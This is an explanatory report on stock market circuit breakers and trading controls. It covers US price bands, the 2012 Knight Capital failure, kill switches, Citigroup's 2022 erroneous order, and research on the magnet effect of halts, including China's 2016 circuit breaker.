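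### How a price band works

For a large company in the group with 5 percent bands, the system first calculates a reference price, the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. If that price is $40, the lower band is $38 and the upper band is $42. A data processor that combines prices from all the exchanges calculates these numbers and sends them out, and no exchange may allow a trade below $38 or above $42.

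The reference price changes only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent and the old reference has stood for at least 30 seconds, according to CertFuel, a study site for brokers' exams. If the average slips from $40 to $39.70, a change of 0.75 percent, the bands don't move. If it falls to $39.50, the bands move to about $37.53 and $41.48. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays in force.

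Suppose many sellers arrive while the reference price is still $40. They use up every buy order above $38, and the lowest offer to sell drops to exactly $38. The stock enters a "limit state", in which trades at $38 are still allowed. The data feed shows buy orders below that price, such as one at $37.50, but marks them as impossible to execute. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute trading pause everywhere. According to the plan's website, LULD Plan, the exchange may extend the pause by another five minutes.

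The 15-second wait distinguishes a brief gap in the order book from a more lasting shortage of buyers. A large sell order that reaches the band may attract buyers within a second or two, in which case a halt would be unnecessary. Trading programs can respond within 15 seconds, but a person can hardly find out what has happened in that time, so the five-minute pause gives people longer to do so.

The listing exchange ends the pause with a reopening auction. In ordinary trading, each sell order goes to whichever buyer is waiting at that instant. The auction instead collects orders throughout the pause and looks for the one price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose the orders look like this:

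| Price | Shares people will buy at this price | Shares people will sell at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37.50 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| $37.00 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $36.50 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The auction price is $37.00, and everyone who trades in the auction pays or receives that price, including a buyer who was willing to pay $37.50. The stock has fallen below the old lower band, but with 5,000 shares on each side of the auction. New bands then form around the new price. A halt without an auction would release all the waiting orders at once into an empty order book, the condition that originally caused the trouble.

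Band widths depend on the stock. The plan divides stocks into two categories, Tier 1 and Tier 2, which are not levels of severity. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) sets out the categories and the percentages. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, as well as exchange-traded products (mostly ETFs) that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 contains all other covered stocks and products.

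| Reference price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

Low-priced shares need wide bands because a move of a few cents is a large percentage of their price. Some funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily movement of whatever they follow, and the plan multiplies their bands by the same factor. A Tier 2 fund priced above $3 that triples its index's daily movement has a 30 percent band. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the band for Tier 1 shares priced above $3 widens to 10 percent.

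### 24 August 2015

The first serious test of the bands came on a Monday morning in August 2015, after a slump in Chinese shares had spread around the world. US shares opened sharply lower, and the rule repeatedly halted trading. The SEC counted 1,278 halts, with 327 exchange-traded products affected, according to The TRADE, a trading-industry magazine. SEC Commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in ETFs, about 85 percent of the day's total, Markets Media reported. On those figures, trading in each affected product halted more than three times on average.

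Some ETFs sold that morning for far less than their holdings were worth, even though they should have been among the steadier things to own, since each holds many different shares. Arbitrage of the kind that links futures to shares normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but a trading firm can profit from a gap only if it knows what the shares are worth. The SEC's study drew attention to the New York exchange's manual openings that morning, in which dealers had to make sense of erratic quotes before they started trading. Until a share opened, nobody had a reliable price for it, so firms could not tell whether an ETF was cheap.

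The halts probably added to this uncertainty. Buying an ETF during the fall became riskier because a pause a minute later could prevent the buyer from selling it. If a five-minute pause ended before the underlying shares had opened, traders in the reopening auction had no better information than when the pause began. The price of the stock or fund could then quickly reach its new band and trigger another pause. A five-minute pause suited one stock in trouble on an otherwise normal day, but not hundreds of linked products in trouble at the same time.

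The exchanges changed the plan in several stages. An amendment approved in April 2016 made the previous day's closing price the first reference price for stocks that open without a trade. The plan had used the midpoint between the opening buy and sell quotes, which could be far from any sensible value when the quotes were wide apart.

The next change, approved in January 2017, dealt with reopening. Under the original plan, other exchanges could start trading a stock again after ten minutes even if its listing exchange had not reopened it. Now everyone has to wait for the listing exchange's auction, however long it takes, and nobody may resume without new bands. The exchanges also adopted a common way of running these auctions. In the $40 example, where the stock stopped at $38, the first auction can't set a price below $36.10, which is 5 percent less than $38. If the orders would produce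 a lower price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit by another 5 percent. It repeats this until buyers and sellers can be matched within the limit, so the pause lasts longer when the imbalance is worse.

These repairs were slow. In August 2017, two years after the failure, the exchanges postponed the start of the latest changes, according to a filing on their behalf, *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023). The SEC made the plan permanent in April 2019. The exchanges also removed the double-width bands that had applied in the first 15 minutes of each day.

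The $2 million line between the two groups of exchange-traded products has survived from the stopgap pauses of 2010. Jarkowski admits that the exchanges had no time to study it properly after the flash crash, and they copied it into the new plan in 2012 without further analysis. When they finally studied it, using data from late 2019 to mid-2021 and a comparison of price movements during 2021, the assumption behind it seemed wrong. Ordinary Tier 2 products were slightly less volatile than Tier 1 company shares, yet their bands were twice as wide.

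The exchanges asked to give nearly all exchange-traded products the narrower bands. They found that after trades the narrower bands would have blocked, prices moved back towards their earlier level more than 60 percent of the time within five and ten minutes. This suggests that many of those trades took place at poor prices. Objectors replied that narrower bands would make it harder for the market to find the right price. The SEC rejected the change in September 2024 because the exchanges had not shown that it met the legal standard. The exchanges were therefore unable to change a threshold they had introduced easily, and in a hurry, 14 years earlier.

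### When the bands themselves were wrong

On 3 June 2024, the system halted stocks trading at reasonable prices because faulty price bands made them appear to be outside their permitted range. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), whose systems a New York Stock Exchange subsidiary operates, calculates the bands for shares listed on that exchange. In a statement reproduced by The Stack (2024), the CTA reported a problem with the bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. that may have come from new software it had been introducing that morning.

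FTF News (2024) reported that the exchange said the fault had halted up to 40 stocks and funds, while its notices listed 49 that might have been affected. Engineers fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the previous version of the software. If the backup had been updated at the same time, the exchange would have had no unaffected system to switch to.

Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, had closed the previous Friday at $627,400. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reports that around a dozen trades took place at $185.10 at about 9:50 a.m. A working price band should have prevented this 99.97 percent fall. Fortune (2024) calculated that $925 spent at that price would have bought shares worth more than $3 million. The exchange cancelled all trades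 in that minute at or below $603,718.30, about 4 percent under Friday's close.

The faulty bands may not fully explain those trades. Joe Saluzzi, a trader quoted in Markets Media (2024), objected that a sale at $185 should first have used up all the buy orders at higher prices, with or without a band. The fault may therefore have removed a safeguard while something else also went wrong.

The exchange also had to separate the mistaken halts from the justified ones, because some stocks may have reached their proper limits that morning. James Angel, a finance professor, asked how anybody could cancel a halt afterward. An exchange can reverse a bad trade by returning the money and the shares, but it can't let an investor go back and sell during the minutes when a halt prevented her.

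In one respect this was worse than the flash crash. Every exchange uses the same bands, so one error reaches all of them, although sharing the bands also prevents the leakage between exchanges seen in 2010. Within the same hour, a single faulty source halted trading in healthy stocks and, it appears, failed to stop trades at absurd prices in another stock.

### Trading outside regular hours

The bands apply only during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York, and CertFuel's guide still describes the plan that way. Longer trading days therefore leave more hours uncovered. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a new exchange, to trade for up to 23 hours on weekdays once the necessary systems were ready. A share that falls 20 percent at 3 a.m. doesn't trigger the plan's 15-second limit state or five-minute pause, so any protection has to come from limits that the trading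 venue or broker sets.

Applying the daytime formula at night would also cause problems. Few people trade then, and the reference price stays the same when five minutes pass without a trade. If a company whose stock last traded at $40 announced terrible results at 9 p.m., the lower band would still be $38, based on a price from before the news. The stock might have to pause several times to reach a price that buyers and sellers already agreed on, and very few people would be awake to take part in the auctions.

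## Knight Capital and the broker's duty to stop its own orders

Price limits catch a faulty trading program only if it moves prices far enough and fast enough. US regulators rely on brokers to stop the faulty orders. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC made this a legal duty for brokers in the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC first penalised a firm under the rule in the case of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, Knight sent out faulty orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

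### What the rule requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers a broker's own trading and that of customers who send orders straight to an exchange through the broker's connection. Paragraph (b) of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires written procedures and controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. A broker doesn't break the rule just because a bad order gets through, since the test is whether its controls were reasonable.

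Under paragraph (c), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. If a customer has a limit of $10 million and has used $9.5 million of it, the broker must reject an order for another $1 million, even if the order looks normal. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, either singly or over a short period. It must keep unauthorised people off the trading systems, block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, and ensure that surveillance staff get immediate reports of completed trades.

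Nearly all the checks on incoming orders have to be automatic. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may check an order by hand only if people handle the whole trade by hand, for example when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person.

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker may change limits during the day, because a customer in a hurry has reason to raise its own. The broker can use software from an exchange or another company independent of the customer, but it has to investigate for itself whether the software works. As the only exception, a broker may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. It can't hand over the credit,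 capital or error checks, and it remains responsible for all the checks, including those it hands over.

Paragraph (e) requires a review at least once a year, after which the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, using what the SEC staff call reasonable business judgment, whereas a market-wide halt begins at a 7 percent fall for everybody. The broker must be ready to show why it picked a figure and how that figure limits its losses. This flexibility is hard to avoid, because a limit that suits a huge pension fund would be useless for a small trading firm. But it means that the company setting the limit loses business whenever the limit blocks an order.

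The rule requires something closer to a filter, which lets good orders through and rejects bad ones. It never uses the words "kill switch." A capital limit can work like a switch once a firm reaches it, because the filter then rejects every order that would add to the firm's exposure. This only works if someone has connected the limit to the system that sends the orders.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

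Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which took "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a change Knight made for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August.

The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. They planned to delete the old code, after which the flag would activate the new function instead.

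Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier stage of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. If a customer then wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg sent child orders for 100 shares each, it would keep buying indefinitely instead of stopping after ten trades.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

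When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy them back.

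The protections described in the previous section hardly helped. Eight weeks later, a group of exchanges, brokers and investors explained in a letter to the SEC, the Industry Working Group's *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), that volume had been extraordinary but prices had not moved very far. So single-stock circuit breakers did not stop the trading before it did serious harm, and the rules on cancelling bad trades gave no means of reversing it.

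This is a little hard to reconcile with the SEC's finding that 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. The prices probably moved too slowly to trigger the single-stock pauses. In 2012, a pause required a move of 10 percent within five minutes, and a program that trades steadily for 45 minutes can push a price that far without triggering one.

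### Warnings without a stop

Knight had warnings before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The same missing code caused these emails and was already affecting orders for early trading. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had checks, but most of them examined customers' orders as they came in, and the 212 orders had nothing wrong with them. The fault occurred later, inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. One check did limit the prices of child orders, but it didn't apply to orders like these, which Knight had received before the market opened and which were intended for the opening auction.

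The unwanted positions collected in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had limited this account to $2 million, but the positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second. Knight's systems kept sending orders because the firm had not set up the limit to block them.

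The main risk monitor, PMON, had the same weakness. It showed positions only after trades took place, and it depended on a person watching the screen. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. On busy days it ran late and showed inaccurate figures. Senior staff noticed positions building up when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

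Knight already used automatic stops in some of its trading. The SEC noted that one of the firm's trading groups had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their results breached a set limit.

The required reviews missed all of this. Knight's compliance department mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is not what the rule requires. He hadn't noticed the mistake, and eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar one. Such signatures make clear who is responsible, but at Knight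 they did not reveal the missing control.

### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the problem while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

The guess was understandable, since the trouble had begun on the new code's first day. But orders were still arriving with the flag, and the seven servers now ran Power Peg in response, as the eighth had, so the repair made more orders go wrong. The SEC gave no separate figure for the added damage.

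Going back to an earlier version can be the right repair, as it was for the faulty New York price bands in June 2024, where the old software had worked properly a few days earlier. Knight's engineers, however, were restoring a function that nobody had used for nine years, probably without knowing it was there.

Knight could have disconnected SMARS without diagnosing the fault. Doing so would have delayed customers' ordinary orders, since SMARS handled at least 1 percent of US share trading. Engineers who first have to weigh such a delay during an emergency will naturally prefer to look for the bug. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC's rule never mentions a kill switch, but in practice it came to require brokers to know when to use one.

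Citigroup's London business had a smaller accident of this kind in May 2018, described in the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large British financial firms. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares in the closing auction, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, into the auction with no limit on price and no matching sale. The closing price jumped and then fell back the next morning, leaving Citigroup with a loss of $2.7 million. The loss came from the hurried attempt to get around a limit that had stopped the original orders harmlessly.

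The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the fault had cost. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent such a loss and still failed to, which suggests that firms are poor at judging rare faults in systems that normally work.

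### Where the kill switch came from

The exchanges and the industry brought the term "kill switch" into the discussion. In a September 2012 letter, the Industry Working Group proposed that each exchange track every broker's exposure during the day and shut off any broker that exceeded its limit. The group wanted the limits to be compulsory.

The group's measure adds up the size of a firm's position in each stock, whether the firm has bought or sold. A broker that has bought $600 of one stock and sold short $400 of another has an exposure of $1,000, while subtracting one from the other would give $200. Knight's exposure was $6.65 billion by the group's measure but only about $350 million after subtraction, because the faulty program was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts.

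The SEC held a public meeting on trading technology on 2 October 2012. According to an exchange's filing that the SEC (2013) published, most participants supported letting exchanges cut off a firm whose trading threatened the market. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade said that firms would be reluctant to cut themselves off, and so might choose thresholds that would not trigger when needed.

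In September 2013, after trading in Nasdaq-listed shares was interrupted, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, met the heads of the exchanges. The SEC (2013) listed next steps that included rule amendments for "kill switches" to shut down trading after technological failures. The tools that followed were optional. In its filing, NYSE MKT described its version as a backstop and warned that using it would not automatically satisfy federal rules.

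Nasdaq's kill switch, described in an SEC notice (2014), has each firm set a maximum exposure for each identifier it trades under. Nasdaq emails the firm when its completed trades reach 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of that amount. If the firm exceeds the limit, Nasdaq cancels its open orders and blocks new ones. Nasdaq does not cancel orders in the last minutes before an auction, when its rules forbid cancellation.

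To resume trading, the firm must contact Nasdaq's staff and explain what triggered the switch and why it is now safe to trade. A market-wide halt, by contrast, ends after 15 minutes whether or not anybody understands the fall. A timer is good enough when the market only needs buyers to return, because the reopening auction tests whether they have, but waiting 15 minutes doesn't fix a software fault.

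However, a firm can decline to use the switch, and can raise its limit during the day as it gets close. Nasdaq also measures only what the firm does on Nasdaq, so a broker with a limit of $100 million on each of ten exchanges could build up almost $1 billion of exposure without reaching any of those limits. The Working Group had suggested that an exchange might warn the others when it cut a firm off, but noted that not all firms belong to every exchange.

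Similar tools spread to other markets. The SEC (2015) approved an optional kill switch for Nasdaq's options market after receiving no comment letters. In futures, Markets Media reported that every broker responding to an industry survey already had some way to stop orders. The trading firm Citadel argued that the switch belonged with trading platforms because they can monitor a very large number of firms at once. The FIA, the futures industry's trade association, called kill switches a last resort and placed more trust in narrow checks close to where each order originates. Knight's case supports the FIA's view of such checks, since comparing the orders entering and leaving SMARS could have caught the fault almost immediately. It also shows that a firm still needs a kill switch, because Knight didn't have that check and hadn't realised it was missing.

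### Limits too high to stop anything

Steinberg's worry proved correct even for the compulsory checks. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million, then the largest SEC penalty under the rule, over limits that were too high to work. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could exceed two months of normal trading. Some trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

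Merrill's faulty orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Shares in Anadarko Petroleum and in Qualys, a software company, each fell 99 percent and recovered within seconds. Another order took nearly 3 percent off Google's share price in less than a second. *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016), a summary by the law firm Cadwalader, says that missing or inadequate checks affected several trading desks and that Merrill had not properly reviewed whether its checks worked.

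Incentives are a more likely explanation than ignorance, since Bank of America Merrill Lynch had belonged to the working group that wrote to the SEC after Knight's loss. A limit that is too low blocks customers' genuine orders and draws complaints the same day, while one that is too high does no harm until an erroneous order falls below it.

The words "reasonably designed" allowed the SEC to punish a firm for limits that had little practical effect. Merrill's limit of 25 million shares would have satisfied a rule that merely required brokers to have one. But the SEC acted years after the disruptions, and the rule did not specify a limit in advance.

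### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created a set of orders worth $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what followed. The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of minus one instead. The screen therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see the first 18 without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which no trader could override, but most were "soft blocks", which the trader dismissed together with one click. A final window showed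 the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's controls stopped most of the money but not all of it:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created a set of orders | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some of them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
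| Automatic controls suspended others after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled everything, at 9:10 a.m., Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The algorithm that carried out the sales also limited the damage, because it was designed to spread each order over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. Knight's program, by contrast, sent its orders as fast as it could. A slow default pace protects against mistakes that no check was designed to catch, although these sales still moved prices across Europe.

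A hard block on the total value of the orders would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London had only a soft block on the total, and that morning its warning could not show the total because of the missing price data. London also had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, but the intended orders averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be 12,000 times that size and still pass.

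Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup loosened this limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the orders, and the FCA found that the 5 percent limit would have suspended more. Emergency changes to a limit probably need an expiry date, because a limit that is too loose causes no daily problems that would prompt a review.

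Human monitoring failed too. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

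The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. Such tests can confirm that every control works as designed but miss an order that gets past all of them. Knight's 2011 review had much the same weakness. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added the $4 billion block in London, cut the limit per stock to $250 million and restored the 5 percent setting.

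### Europe's explicit kill switch

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this information when they saw positions building up in a shared account.

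The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm doesn't need one button connected to all its systems. It can combine switches with procedures, as long as a single decision immediately withdraws all its orders or any group of them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to have kill functionality, so that they can cancel a member's orders when the member can't do so itself, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after an official suspension. In the United States, a firm can choose not to use Nasdaq's switch.

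Cancelling waiting orders would not have been enough at Knight, because new orders kept coming and quickly turned into trades. The regulation also requires a firm to limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat itself. Once the strategy reaches the limit, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A sensible limit would probably have stopped Power Peg early. Firms must also plan how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, write a policy for using the kill functionality, train their staff and test the arrangements every year. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them.

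Britain kept these requirements when it left the EU, but they did not prevent Citigroup's accident. At 9:07 a.m. the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would profit if shares rose. Instead, it showed a position of $800 million that would profit if they fell, and the position was growing rapidly. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders after several attempts, which took about another three minutes. Citigroup could have cancelled the orders during the first eleven minutes, but nobody there had realised that they were its own.

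## Do halts calm selling or hasten it? China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

Investors know the rules for market-wide halts and can watch the index approach the threshold, so unlike a faulty trading program nearing its limit, they may change their behavior before trading stops. The effect of a halt therefore depends on what people do before it as well as during it. Economists have good reasons to expect either calmer or faster selling, and the few halts so far don't settle which effect is larger.

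### What a pause can give buyers

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) attributes market crashes partly to the limits of ordinary orders. A buyer who places a market order learns the price only after the trade, while one who places a limit order has to choose a price before seeing what other people's orders reveal. This missing information leads to errors in prices, which grow large when trading volume suddenly surges.

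Suppose a share worth about $50 last traded at $45, and sell orders are arriving fast. A bargain hunter who sends a market order might pay $44, or $52 if other bargain hunters buy first. A limit order at $45 caps the price, but it is most likely to trade if the price keeps falling, perhaps because the sellers know something the buyer doesn't. A sensible bargain hunter therefore buys less or waits, just when the market needs buyers.

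Greenwald and Stein argue that a properly designed halt may ease this problem and help the market absorb the surge. A halt that only stopped trading would leave buyers with the same two kinds of order when it ended. A reopening auction helps more because it collects everyone's orders before setting a price.

### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

The magnet effect comes from Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). A fund that has to sell 10,000 shares today, for example to pay departing investors, would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt might stop the afternoon sale, the fund is better off selling everything in the morning at a worse price. That extra selling moves the market closer to the halt threshold, which gives the next fund the same reason to hurry, even if nobody has panicked or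 heard bad news.

Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. As traders move to the smaller market, prices there become more variable. Prices in the main market vary less, but it also becomes less liquid, and a regulator who watched only that market could wrongly conclude that the halt had worked.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the problem to a bank run, in which people withdraw money because they expect others to do so. Circuit breakers are the standard tool against such runs in share markets, but a badly set breaker can start one.

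*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives a magnet effect in a model market without runs, hidden information or a shortage of buyers. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. They can trade at any moment and lend to each other. If the share price falls by a set percentage, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

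Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value the share at $100 and own 80 percent of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90, the price is about $98. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. The borrowing is safe as long as the optimists can sell some shares whenever the price drops.

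Closing the market takes that escape away. An optimist with $100 of her own and $50 of borrowed money holds $150 of shares. If the shares lose more than two thirds of their value before she can sell, she can't repay the loan. In the model, optimists therefore sell enough shares to pay off all their debt before a closure. The pessimists have to buy those shares, so the price must fall to their valuation of $90, even though they hold only a small share of the wealth.

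Because everybody can work this out beforehand, the optimists start to repay their loans as the threshold gets closer, and the price falls from the average valuation towards the pessimists'. Bad news then lowers the price both because the company is worth less and because a closure has become more likely. The price moves further than it would without a circuit breaker, so it is more volatile and more likely to hit the threshold.

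Surprisingly, the effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would start at about $95, only $5 above the pessimists' valuation, compared with $8 in the first case.

The model also implies that regulators who choose a threshold using records from years without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often it will trigger, and may set it too tight. A tight limit has some benefit in the model because it makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, but it also makes medium-sized gaps more common.

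The 2017 draft assumes a market that already works perfectly, so interrupting trade predictably makes investors worse off. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that a circuit breaker can help or harm investors overall, depending on how much of their trading spreads risk and how much is mistaken speculation.

This is consistent with Greenwald and Stein, who describe how a pause helps buyers once it has begun, and both effects could occur on the same afternoon. But a borrower has much more to fear from a closure that lasts until the next day than from one that lasts 15 minutes, so the model should apply best to rules that end trading for the day.

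### China's four days

China had such a rule for four trading days. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 percent in either direction, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, the market closed until the next day.

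On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of 2016, the index was down about 4 percent for most of the morning, and its loss reached 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. After the pause, the loss grew to 7 percent in less than seven minutes, and the market closed at 1:33. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day about two minutes later, after roughly 14 minutes of trading in total.

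After the first day, the CSRC said the rule had provided some cooling-off and that the market needed time to adjust to it, according to 科技日报's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). By Thursday night it had decided to suspend the rule. In a statement quoted in Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the CSRC blamed a "magnet effect" for drawing investors into selling as the index neared the thresholds. It maintained, however, that the rule had not been the main cause of the falls.

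Trading on Monday does look like a rush to sell. The bank UBS calculated that the last six minutes accounted for about 11 percent of the day's turnover in CSI 300 shares, in an analysis published by 鉅亨網 (2016), a Taiwanese financial news site. The market had been open for about 140 minutes, so trading in those six minutes ran at about two and a half times the average pace. UBS thought that fear of being unable to trade had made investors sell faster. But some surge was likely anyway, because investors had spent the 15-minute halt making decisions they could not act on.

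Investors had other reasons to sell. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on Friday. The yuan, China's currency, had fallen to its lowest in five years, and new figures showed manufacturing shrinking for a tenth month. By Thursday's close, shares had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Hong Kong shares, which the mainland rule did not cover, had fallen 7 percent. The Hong Kong decline suggests that part of the mainland decline had a shared cause, but the two markets differ too much to attribute the rest to the circuit breaker.

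Shanghai Daily's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* argued that the rule had worsened the fall but hadn't started it, since Chinese shares had also plunged in August and November 2015, when no such rule existed. The main Shanghai index rose almost 2 percent on Friday, but the CSRC had also announced new limits on large shareholders' sales the day before, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from suspending the circuit breaker.

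In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect minute by minute in Chinese index futures. They compared the last ten trading days of 2015 with the four days when the circuit breaker was in force, excluding trading after the first halt on each day. They then tested whether prices behaved differently as the CSI 300 approached the 5 percent threshold.

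Even very close to the threshold, the next minute's price was about as likely to rise as to fall, and ordinary volatility did not increase. But sudden jumps became more common. For each percentage point the index moved towards the threshold, the chance of a jump in any given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent over the four days. Trading volume also rose, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. Jian and colleagues conclude that people were in more of a hurry to trade, not that market makers had withdrawn.

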